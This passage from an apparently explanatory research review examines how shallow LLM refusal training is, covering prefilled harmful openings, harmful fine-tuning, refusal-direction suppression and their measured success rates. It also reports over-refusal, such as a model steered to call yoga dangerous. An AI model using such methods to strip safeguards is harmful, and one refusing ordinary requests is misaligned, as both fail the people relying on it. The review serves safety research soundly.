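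So a few hundred examples were enough to teach refusals that start as late as the hundredth token. This favours the explanation from predictability over the explanation from position, but it isn't decisive, because nobody compared how quickly the model learned at different depths. It also shows that shallowness results from how developers have trained models, not from a limit on what fine-tuning can do. The order of the training examples can also matter. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), ordinary training reduced the log-probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by an average of 3.3, and training in stages reduced it by 9.0. A reduction of 3.3 makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, so ordinary training had some effect at that depth too.

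Later tests showed that recovery training has limits. Zhang and colleagues tested models trained this way on much longer harmful beginnings and found that the refusal rate fell with length, to about 40% at 500 tokens. They describe this as an arms race in which training pushes the point of failure further back. Lyu and colleagues found that a model may also start to refuse, run into a harmful passage in the middle of its refusal, and continue the harmful text. When that passage was 25 tokens long, models given the kind of recovery training Qi and colleagues used produced harmful replies 18.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% when the same amount of harmful text came at the very start. Training on interruptions at the worst of several random places lowered the mid-refusal rate to 2.7%, but did slightly worse on harmful text at the start, with a rate of 6.5% instead of 3.8%.

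In each case the model learned to handle roughly the situations it had practised. Recovery training made the change deeper, but it didn't produce a general rule such as "stop whenever the text becomes harmful".

The model may still contain the information needed for such a rule. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful and harmless answers, and read the model's activations at that marker. A linear classifier could use these activations to tell harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. It worked at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, even on a DeepSeek model that seldom refused. In well-aligned models, inserting the marker was often enough to make the model reconsider, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% at a depth of 500 tokens. This suggests that the models represent harm throughout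 a reply but have learned to act on it mainly at the start, so the thin part may be the link between recognising harm and refusing.

### Protecting the first five tokens

If refusal depends so heavily on the first few tokens, keeping those tokens fixed should protect it from later training. Qi and colleagues found that without this protection, six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed the first tokens most.

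Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on conversation summaries raised the attack success rate to about 22% within ten updates, and several hundred more added only a few points. Qi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: the model has learned to open ordinary replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new examples start directly with the answer. On this account, the model gives their first tokens very low probability, which makes the gradient there very large, and the resulting update disturbs refusals too.

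Their remedy changes the training objective so that each token has its own limit on how far the model may drift from the original assistant. As training raises a token's probability, the push to raise it further shrinks by the factor

w = 2 / (1 + rᵝ)

where r is the ratio of the new probability to the original one and β sets the strictness. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token has become ten times as likely, a strict β of 2 leaves about 2% of the push, while a loose β of 0.1 leaves 89%. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for everything after that.

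The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The middle column gives the rate of harmful replies after training on the 100 harmful examples. The last column gives accuracy on school mathematics after separate training on mathematics problems, as a check that the model could still learn something useful.

| Constraint | Harmful replies | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
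| Loose on all tokens (0.1) | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Medium on all tokens (0.5) | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| Strict on all tokens (2) | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Tighter on the first five only | 4.6% | 37.4% |

Constraining the first five tokens gave nearly all the safety of constraining every token, and the model could still learn. This is stronger evidence for thinness than the KL measurements, because the researchers intervened on the early positions rather than only observing a difference there. The constraint also worked on the Gemma assistant, where it cut the rate of harmful replies after the same training from 81.6% to 1.9%.

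Some of the improvement came from a slow start. The constrained runs also began with ten updates at a reduced learning rate, because the constraint has no effect until the model has started to drift. Qi and colleagues tested the two parts separately. With harmful training examples, the slow start alone did not reduce the rate of harmful replies (89.4%), the constraint alone brought it down to 29.1%, and using both brought it down to 4.6%. With the conversation summaries, the slow start alone cut the rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constraint alone left it at 23.1%. A company worried only about accidental damage from harmless data might get most of the benefit from the slow start.

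With the constraint in force, the refusal behaviour comes close to passing the protection test for a separable component. But the protection depends on whoever runs the training applying the constraint, not on any boundary inside the model. The constraint covers the model's output at five positions, and training can still change any weight that helps produce that output. A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose the constraint on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

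Deeper alignment also does not replace the constraint. After recovery training, fine-tuning on the harmful examples still raised the rate of harmful replies to 55.2%, which is lower than the 88.9% without recovery training but not safe. Adding the constraint and the slow start to that model brought the rate to 5.2%, about the same as for the original assistant. How far alignment extends into a reply and how well it survives further training are separate properties, and improving one helps the other only to a limited extent.

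### Models that think before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This ought to give them room to evaluate whether a request is acceptable. It could also make "the first few tokens" an outdated description, because the answer may now start thousands of tokens into the output.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this on four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers gave the models thousands of harmful and harmless requests and had four classifiers vote on whether each final answer was a refusal. They then trained a linear probe to predict the outcome from the model's activations at the first thinking token, before any visible reasoning.

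The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second probe that used the first word but not the activations behind it did little better than guessing, presumably because the models' reasoning starts with much the same words whatever the request.

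To find out what the thinking adds, Ri and colleagues cut it off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. They scored how much the answers disagreed, on a scale where fair coin flips would give 0.875 and a request whose answers split 95 to 5 would give 0.19. Every model scored below 0.2 after only the first 20% of the thinking, so the outcome was usually settled by then.

The reasoning often makes the outcome look undecided when it is already fixed. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts contained at least one reversal, in which the model seemed to lean towards refusing and then towards complying, or the other way round. Between 71% and 92% of these reversals had no detectable effect on the final answer, and about three-quarters came after the outcome was fixed. Switching thinking off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where thinking did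 change the outcome, it made each model either better at refusing harmful requests or better at answering harmless ones, but not both.

Other work puts the decision somewhat later. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that fixing a particular reasoning text greatly reduces the variation in whether a model refuses. If different texts for the same request lead to different outcomes, the outcome can't have been fully determined before the reasoning began. This is compatible with what Ri and colleagues found, since their probe was imperfect and much can happen in the first fifth of a long text. They also studied only models of moderate size, and larger ones may use their reasoning differently. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a second vulnerable point. In poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal signal of refusal drops sharply as the reasoning ends and the answer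 begins, while better-aligned models show little or no drop.

An early decision can be complex, however, because a model passes the entire request through all its layers before it produces its first token. In the experiments of Ri and colleagues, the signal was weak through most of the request and rose steeply near its end, as one would expect if the model were evaluating the request as a whole. A change confined to a few token positions can still draw on much of the model. Ri and colleagues leave open whether the early signal comes from pretraining or from a later stage.

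Developers can also make the early decision explicit. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a label such as "refuse" or "comply", and then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model when the label matched the known nature of the conversation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. Even before this training, supplying the label "refuse" produced a safe reply every time, much as a refusal opening did for base models in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

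The label didn't make refusal independently adjustable, although an operator can read it and change it in one step. The model still chooses which label to write using weights that it uses for everything else. The trained model's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another.

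## Changes inside the model: the refusal direction

If a model has usually determined whether it will refuse before it writes a word, its activations must carry that decision. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models and concluded that a single direction controls refusal in each. If they are right, refusal is as thin as a behaviour can be, measured by the number of directions that control it. Later researchers have found more directions, several kinds of refusal and a separate signal for harm, so the single-direction claim needs qualification.

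### Finding the direction and testing it

Arditi and colleagues recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The average for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones gives a candidate direction, r. They computed a candidate at every layer for each formatting token between the user's instruction and the reply. They then kept the one that best controlled refusal on 32 more instructions of each kind without changing much else.

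At this stage r is only a correlation. The harmful instructions might also be blunter or shorter than the harmless ones, and the averages would pick that up too. To find out whether the direction affects refusal, the researchers changed the activations while the model was running. They either added r to an activation x,

x′ = x + r

or suppressed it, by subtracting the part of x that lies along r:

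x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. Suppose activations have only two entries, and the average activations are (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). Adding r to the average harmless activation gives the average harmful one. Suppressing r in the activation (2, 6) removes the component along r, (3.6, 4.8), and leaves the component at right angles to r, (−1.6, 1.2).

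If suppressing the refusal direction stops a model's refusals, the refusals depended on that direction. If adding it makes the model refuse a harmless request, the direction is enough to trigger a refusal, as long as the rest of the model works normally.

Arditi and colleagues tested models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and almost none of 100 harmless ones. Suppressing the direction led them to answer harmful requests, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model with the direction added refused to list the health benefits of yoga and responded that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

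Suppressing the direction also did little damage to the models' other abilities, so refusal comes close to passing the removal test for a separable component. Scores on general tests fell by less than one point on average. But Qwen 7B's score on school mathematics dropped from 48.1 to 41.8, and all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models learn to refuse.

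In the Llama-2 models, the effect of suppressing the refusal direction depended on the system prompt. With the direction suppressed, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 4.4% when it had the default one, which contains safety guidelines. The same guidelines made little difference to two Qwen models. So at least one family of models can keep refusing through some mechanism that doesn't depend on this direction.

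Arditi and colleagues call their result "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find such directions. They also say that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does, and that the direction might represent something like harm or danger.

### Cones of directions

A difference of averages yields one direction per layer and position, so it can't show whether others would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by training instead. They started from a random direction and adjusted it so that adding more of it would make refusal more likely and suppressing it would stop refusals of harmful requests. A penalty based on KL divergence discouraged any change in the model's answers to harmless requests.

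Suppressing the trained directions reduced truthfulness less than suppressing the averaged ones. On Gemma 2 2B, suppressing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, but suppressing the trained one lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, using the trained directions made the drop about 40% smaller. So part of the drop came from an imprecise estimate of the direction rather than from suppressing refusal itself.

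Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They trained several directions at right angles to one another and required every mixture of them with non-negative weights to control refusal too. These mixtures form a region called a cone. With three directions, the cone is like the corner of a room. The trained directions run along the three edges, and any arrow from the corner into the room is a mixture of them. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones.

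Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Suppressing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers are non-linear and can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed a trained direction at right angles to the averaged one, the averaged direction also became weaker in later layers. Suppressing the averaged direction likewise weakened the trained one. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, "representational independence", which requires that suppressing one direction not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer.

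Several directions met this standard. Each additional direction was harder to find and controlled refusal less well, but the effects accumulated. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing four directions together stopped more refusals than suppressing the averaged direction did. This suggests that refusal in these models relies on several mechanisms, and that the averaged direction is the most convenient way to control them.

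An optimiser might find a direction that controls refusal even though the model never uses it. Wollschläger and colleagues tested one of the independent directions for this and found that adding text optimised to weaken the direction to a prompt could do so. The model's input can therefore affect this direction, although the test doesn't show that ordinary requests do.

These findings are consistent with refusal being thin, since five dimensions is a tiny fraction of the 1,536 to 5,120 available in the Qwen models studied. But they do make "single direction" too strong a term, and *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes the single-direction account as contested.

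### Refusing for other reasons

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when they lack an ability or the question leaves out something essential. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these refusals use the same direction. Joad and colleagues assembled 11 sets of prompts. Six concerned safety, content policy or professional advice, two asked for something the model can't do or treated it as a human being, two were incomplete or unanswerable, and one contained harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. For each set, they computed a difference of averages in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

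The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. The 11 refusal directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, which corresponds to angles of around 60 degrees, so they are clearly related but far from identical. A few pairs were close to right angles. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals based on missing information or ability.

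However, the directions all had much the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them. The test used 100 requests that called for refusal and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the model initially refused exactly half of each group. In Gemma 2 9B, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for requests that called for refusal and at least 93% for harmless ones. The directions made the model refuse more without making it better at telling which requests to refuse.

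The refusals differed in wording. Directions from the prompts that treated the model as human made the model stress that it is a machine. Directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

Those percentages overstate the evidence for a single knob, because nearly every reply at this strength is a refusal, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. At weaker settings, Joad and colleagues found broadly the same trade-off, although the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed the refusal rate.

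Suppression showed the differences more clearly. After the researchers suppressed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the four sets about missing ability or information. Suppressing a direction averaged over prompts from all 11 sets had a much broader effect, stopping 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma. In Gemma, suppressing a direction from any single set stopped at most 14.1%. Suppressing the general safety direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals on this mixed test, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals, so these effects probably depend a lot on which prompts the researchers test.

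The result for the mixed direction may explain why Arditi and colleagues found a single direction so effective. They drew their harmful instructions from four collections. Averaging over varied prompts cancels much of what is specific to each topic and keeps what the refusals have in common.

Joad and colleagues found further signs of a common part using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a small number of features. A small core of features was active for all kinds of refusal, while many others were active for only one or a few. Directions built from ten refusal features per set reproduced the knob effect, but directions built from random features did not. The common part also seems to extend across languages. In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a direction taken from one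 language in which a model has had safety training also works in other languages.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of refusal more closely in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic and with nearly the same wording. One prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of an invented organisation, and another asks for something it should not provide, such as a private person's number. The other two are minimally edited versions of these that the model can safely answer. Subtracting each answerable version from its counterpart removes most of the effect of topic and phrasing.

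The two directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, which lay between a quarter and half of the way through the model. That is higher than the typical figure from Joad and colleagues, probably because closely matched prompts leave fewer irrelevant differences for the averages to pick up. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common axis. This isn't additional evidence, because that figure follows from the cosine. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, the component along the line midway between them is

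√((1 + c) / 2)

which is 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79. Even two directions at right angles would score 0.71.

The overlap was lopsided. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the activations also recognised knowledge refusals, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not much better than guessing. The signals that distinguish the two kinds became strong only in the final layers, where those for safety refusals favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify", because the model commits to refusing before it settles on the grounds.

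This fits the different wordings that Joad and colleagues observed. The pattern may be less clear in practice, because Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six of their models behaved as intended, which excluded the ambiguous cases. Adding their directions also had a strong effect in one Llama model but only a small one in Gemma.

### What fine-tuning adds

A refusal direction in a finished assistant could come from fine-tuning or from pretraining. Base models already refuse some harmful requests. Given 100 such requests in a chat-like format, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, suppressing the chat version's refusal direction removed nearly all refusals, so these base models must already have been using a similar direction. Joad and colleagues take results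 like these to suggest that fine-tuning amplifies an existing mechanism.

LLaMA 1 was the exception. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but often with replies that it did not understand or could not help, and suppressing the direction did not stop it from refusing. It is also the only one of the three models whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. Text collected later contains refusals generated by ChatGPT, so the newer base models may have learned to refuse like an assistant from those examples. If so, the mechanism did come from pretraining, but partly because the pretraining text included output from a model that had already been through safety training.

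In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found less continuity between base models and assistants when they tested refusal directions from each in the other. A direction taken from a finished assistant works in its base model, but the base model's own direction mostly fails in the assistant. The table gives refusal rates for Meta's assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Other developers trained the model in the third row from the same base, using only supervised fine-tuning.

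| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused, direction suppressed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The assistant itself | 1% | 100% |
| The separately fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction also had a very low cosine similarity with those of both fine-tuned models. But a direction that separates true from false statements hardly changed. Du and colleagues used the base model's version of it to flip the assistant's true-or-false judgments about as well as they could with the assistant's own version. The places where the model stores facts barely changed either. So post-training changed how the model represents refusal but left much of its internal organisation intact.

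The base model's direction may have failed partly because of how it was measured rather than because of the mechanism. Even in the base model, suppressing that direction reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. The direction is calculated as a difference of averages, and because the base model seldom refuses, that difference may mix refusal with other differences between harmful and harmless text. Adding the direction had more effect, raising refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59% in the base model and from 1% to 85% in the separately fine-tuned one.

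The refusal direction from that separately fine-tuned model works well in Meta's assistant, even though Meta's assistant does not descend from it. Two teams that started from the same base model and used different data arrived at closely related directions. Either both built on something in the base model that the averaging missed, or similarities in their training data pushed both models the same way. Suppressing the separately fine-tuned model's own direction lowered its refusal rate only from 99% to 79%, so it is also a counterexample to the single-direction account.

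The refusal direction seems to take its lasting form during supervised fine-tuning. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that a direction extracted after supervised fine-tuning kept its effect in four model families through nearly all the later training methods it tested. More safety training can then change which requests activate the direction. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that locate objects in images. Before extra safety training, harmful requests to locate objects produced activations close to those for harmless requests along the refusal direction. Afterwards, these activations had moved towards the harmful end, and the refusal rate for such harmful requests had risen by 76 to 90 percentage points.

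On this evidence, pretrained models can already refuse, and fine-tuning makes refusal far more frequent. It also changes the refusal direction to some extent and connects more kinds of request to it.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal or harm. The two nearly always go together in a well-trained assistant, so *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) examines cases where the model mistakenly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

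They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answers. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The model seems to represent whether a request is harmful first and determine its response a few tokens later, and it can respond wrongly even when it has represented the harmfulness correctly.

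Zhao and colleagues compute a "harmfulness direction" by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. In Llama-2, they report that its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't be used to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

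For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", as if the model considered the request harmful. The answer stays "No" when the refusal direction is added instead. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm.

The cake example can't establish that, because "No" is a word of refusal, and a direction that only promotes such words would produce it however the model assessed the cake. A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' summary of the work also objected that a true refusal would mean declining to answer, and a model that says "No" has answered the question. They replied that the direction may act shallowly, by promoting words of refusal, and left open whether models have any deeper concept of declining.

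The test with a harmful request is more informative. The model normally says "Certainly" when asked whether a request for bomb-making instructions could cause harm, but adding the refusal direction changes its answer to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The direction therefore seems to promote words of refusal rather than a judgment that the request is harmful, though the experiment doesn't establish that this judgment stays intact when the direction is added.

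*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured the harmfulness direction at the same position in 75 training runs and found that in 71 of them it mostly reflected the instruction's last token. If the harmful and harmless prompts end with different punctuation, the direction can therefore capture that difference instead of harm. This problem affects the clustering results more than the question about the cake, where adding the direction changed an explicit answer about harm.

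Fine-tuning can also separate refusal from a model's internal signal of harm. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models stopped refusing, but the signal hardly changed. The signal was also useful for detecting harmful requests. On requests that had been reworded to be persuasive and had got past Qwen2's refusals, a classifier based on the model's own activations was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built for such detection.

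Any-Depth Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues, supports the same distinction. They could detect harm from a model's activations deep into an answer, even in a DeepSeek model that seldom refused. Their detector cut the success rate of several kinds of attack from over 50% to below 3% without changing the model's weights. It kept working after further fine-tuning on either harmless or deliberately harmful data, so the fine-tuning hadn't removed the signal of harm from the model's activations.

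Zhang and colleagues found that the activations for harmful and harmless cases overlapped right after the prompt. As the answer progressed, they separated more cleanly at the inserted marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, but less cleanly at the most recently written token. The initial overlap is roughly what one would expect if Zhao and colleagues are right that activations right after the prompt reflect the model's decision more than the harm. However, the overlap was seen in a two-dimensional plot of a single layer in one Llama model, and such plots can hide differences that exist in the full space.

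If models detect harm but do not always refuse, developers could strengthen the link between detection and refusal instead of teaching models more about harm. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together throughout the prompt and the reply, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

### How much lies behind the switch

The switch itself is thin, in that a handful of directions control whether these models refuse, and the directions for different kinds of refusal have largely the same effect. This doesn't show that the process leading up to the switch is also thin, for the reason given earlier about off switches. Nor does the fact that a linear classifier can detect harm along a single direction, since many layers of the model may have helped produce that signal.

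Several signs suggest that the judgment draws on a good deal of the model. In the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the most effective refusal directions came from layers between about a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, so considerable processing comes before them. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, which makes sense if recognising fraud takes different knowledge from recognising a request for a weapon. Joad and colleagues also found a long tail of specialised features, which is further evidence. It is reasonable to infer that the judgment is not thin, but the evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments measured how many weights or features a model needs to judge a request.

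Much of this judgment probably comes from pretraining. In tests by Du and colleagues, the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 21% of harmful requests but only 1% of harmless ones, so it could already tell many of them apart. Supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to 99% and left the rate for harmless ones at 1%. The model already knew how to refuse, and the training mostly made it do so more reliably when it recognised a request as harmful. Fine-tuning may also have improved its ability to recognise harmful requests, since we can't tell from refusal rates alone how many the base model recognised but answered anyway.

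The refusal direction is only partly separable from the rest of the model. It can be removed cleanly, apart from the loss on TruthfulQA, but it is hard to adjust independently because strengthening it makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), which tests the direction as a repair, notes that later fine-tuning can also shift the layer and token position where it is found. A module containing only this direction would have to rely on the rest of the model to recognise harmful requests.

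## How small a weight change is enough for refusal

The refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations, but building or removing a safety module requires changing its weights. A behaviour controlled by a single direction could still depend on changes to millions of weights.

### Wrappers in synthetic models

The idea of a wrapper, a minimal learned transformation on top of an existing ability, comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They asked whether fine-tuning creates and deletes abilities or only redirects the ones a model already has. This is hard to test in a commercial model because nobody has a full list of its abilities, so they used small models whose abilities they could specify. They compiled some from short programs with a tool called Tracr and trained others on strings of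 letters from an artificial grammar.

In the main task, a model first learned to count the letter "a" in a string and was then fine-tuned to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a". For a string like "abcabbc", the model could get the right answer by counting the two a's as before and adding one.

If the model took this shortcut, it should still contain its old ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose removal would best restore that ability. Removing 5 to 15 of them was enough to restore it, and the model became correspondingly worse at counting b's. Linear probes could also recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's intermediate layers.

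They then retrained the models to count a's, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had often practised counting b's during pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had hardly practised it, the ones where pruning had exposed a wrapper, needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had never learned to count a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The models with little practice saved only about a third of the steps, so for them the pruning result is better evidence that the old ability had survived.

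In a synthetic setting, the researchers know which ability the model started with, so they can check whether it is still there after fine-tuning. But they also designed the shortcut, and adding a shortcut is about as thin as a transformation can be. When they removed the shortcut from the data and raised the learning rate, fine-tuning did change how the compiled model processed its input. So the experiments show that fine-tuning can leave an old ability intact when a wrapper is enough for the new task, but they can't show how often this happens when a large language model learns to refuse.

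Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic check on small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. Two versions of the fine-tuning reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, and 30 steps of retraining raised it to 44% for one and 56% for the other. A model with no twists in its pretraining data also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps.

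### A change that acts mostly on unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, applied the same approach to refusal. Each input in their artificial language combines a task with something to perform it on, like "design a bicycle" or "design a bomb" in English. Neither half makes an input unsafe by itself. The models first learned to follow every instruction, then to answer unsafe combinations with a special "null" token. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer.

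They subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it to get the change ΔW, mainly for the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. As with the earlier rank-one example, we can ask which inputs ΔW responds to and in which directions it shifts the output.

ΔW clearly affected unsafe inputs and barely affected safe ones, especially after DPO. Its output lay mostly in directions that the original matrix hardly used, which make up the null space of that matrix's transpose. Suppose the original matrix only produces outputs whose second entry is zero, such as (3, 0). If ΔW adds (0, 2) for unsafe inputs and nothing for safe ones, an unsafe input that gave (3, 0) now gives (3, 2). No input could produce a nonzero second entry before safety training, so later layers can use it as a flag for unsafe inputs without confusing it with anything else. Jain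 and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why the activations for safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters after safety training.

In real matrices, the line between used and unused directions is less clear. The researchers treated a set of directions as unused if together they held no more than 1% of the original matrix's squared size, so the flag is only approximate.

The most interesting test for a would-be module was to change the strength of ΔW, replacing the original weights W with

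W + αΔW

Setting α to 0 gives the model before safety training, and setting it to 1 gives the model after. The two clusters moved further apart as α rose, even beyond 1. Supervised fine-tuning produced the least robust models of the three methods. Raising α above 1 made these models considerably better at resisting jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around refusals) without hurting their performance on safe inputs.

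In these models, ΔW therefore passes the test of independent adjustment, which the refusal direction fails. A likely reason is that adding a direction shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, whereas ΔW multiplies the input, so the shift it produces varies and can be close to zero for some inputs.

However, the result comes from models that learned an unambiguous rule about which inputs are unsafe, and real requests include many borderline cases. Jain and colleagues did find similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions, but they compared base models with Meta's finished chat models, so ΔW contained all the changes from post-training. ΔW also hardly affected successful jailbreaks, because they produced activations much like those of safe inputs.

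### The loss of reasoning

Safety training can make reasoning models less accurate. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, trying two datasets separately. Every answer in DirectRefusal is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain begin with long reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 test requests that received harmful answers.

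| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then safety training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a "safety tax". Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

tax = max(0, accuracy before safety training − accuracy after it)

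Fine-tuning on the 1,000 short refusals in DirectRefusal lowers reasoning accuracy by 30.9 percentage points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. A drop this large is surprising if safety fine-tuning adds only a thin layer to a model.

### One direction per matrix

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that full fine-tuning changes far more than refusal requires. If a few directions control refusal, restricting training to a few directions should leave reasoning intact. They tested this on three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained each model on DirectRefusal twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with rank-one LoRA adapters on the MLP matrices only.

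For a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix, the size of the MLP matrices in Llama-2 7B, a rank-one adapter has

4,096 + 11,008 = 15,104

trained numbers. Full fine-tuning can change all 4,096 × 11,008 entries separately, which is about 45 million numbers, or some 3,000 times as many.

On 310 requests that violate usage policies, the rank-one adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. Reasoning stayed close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at coding and the 8-billion-parameter model at competition mathematics, while the smallest model sometimes improved. Higher ranks didn't help. Rank one gave the best combination of safety and accuracy on competition mathematics and came close to the best on a science test.

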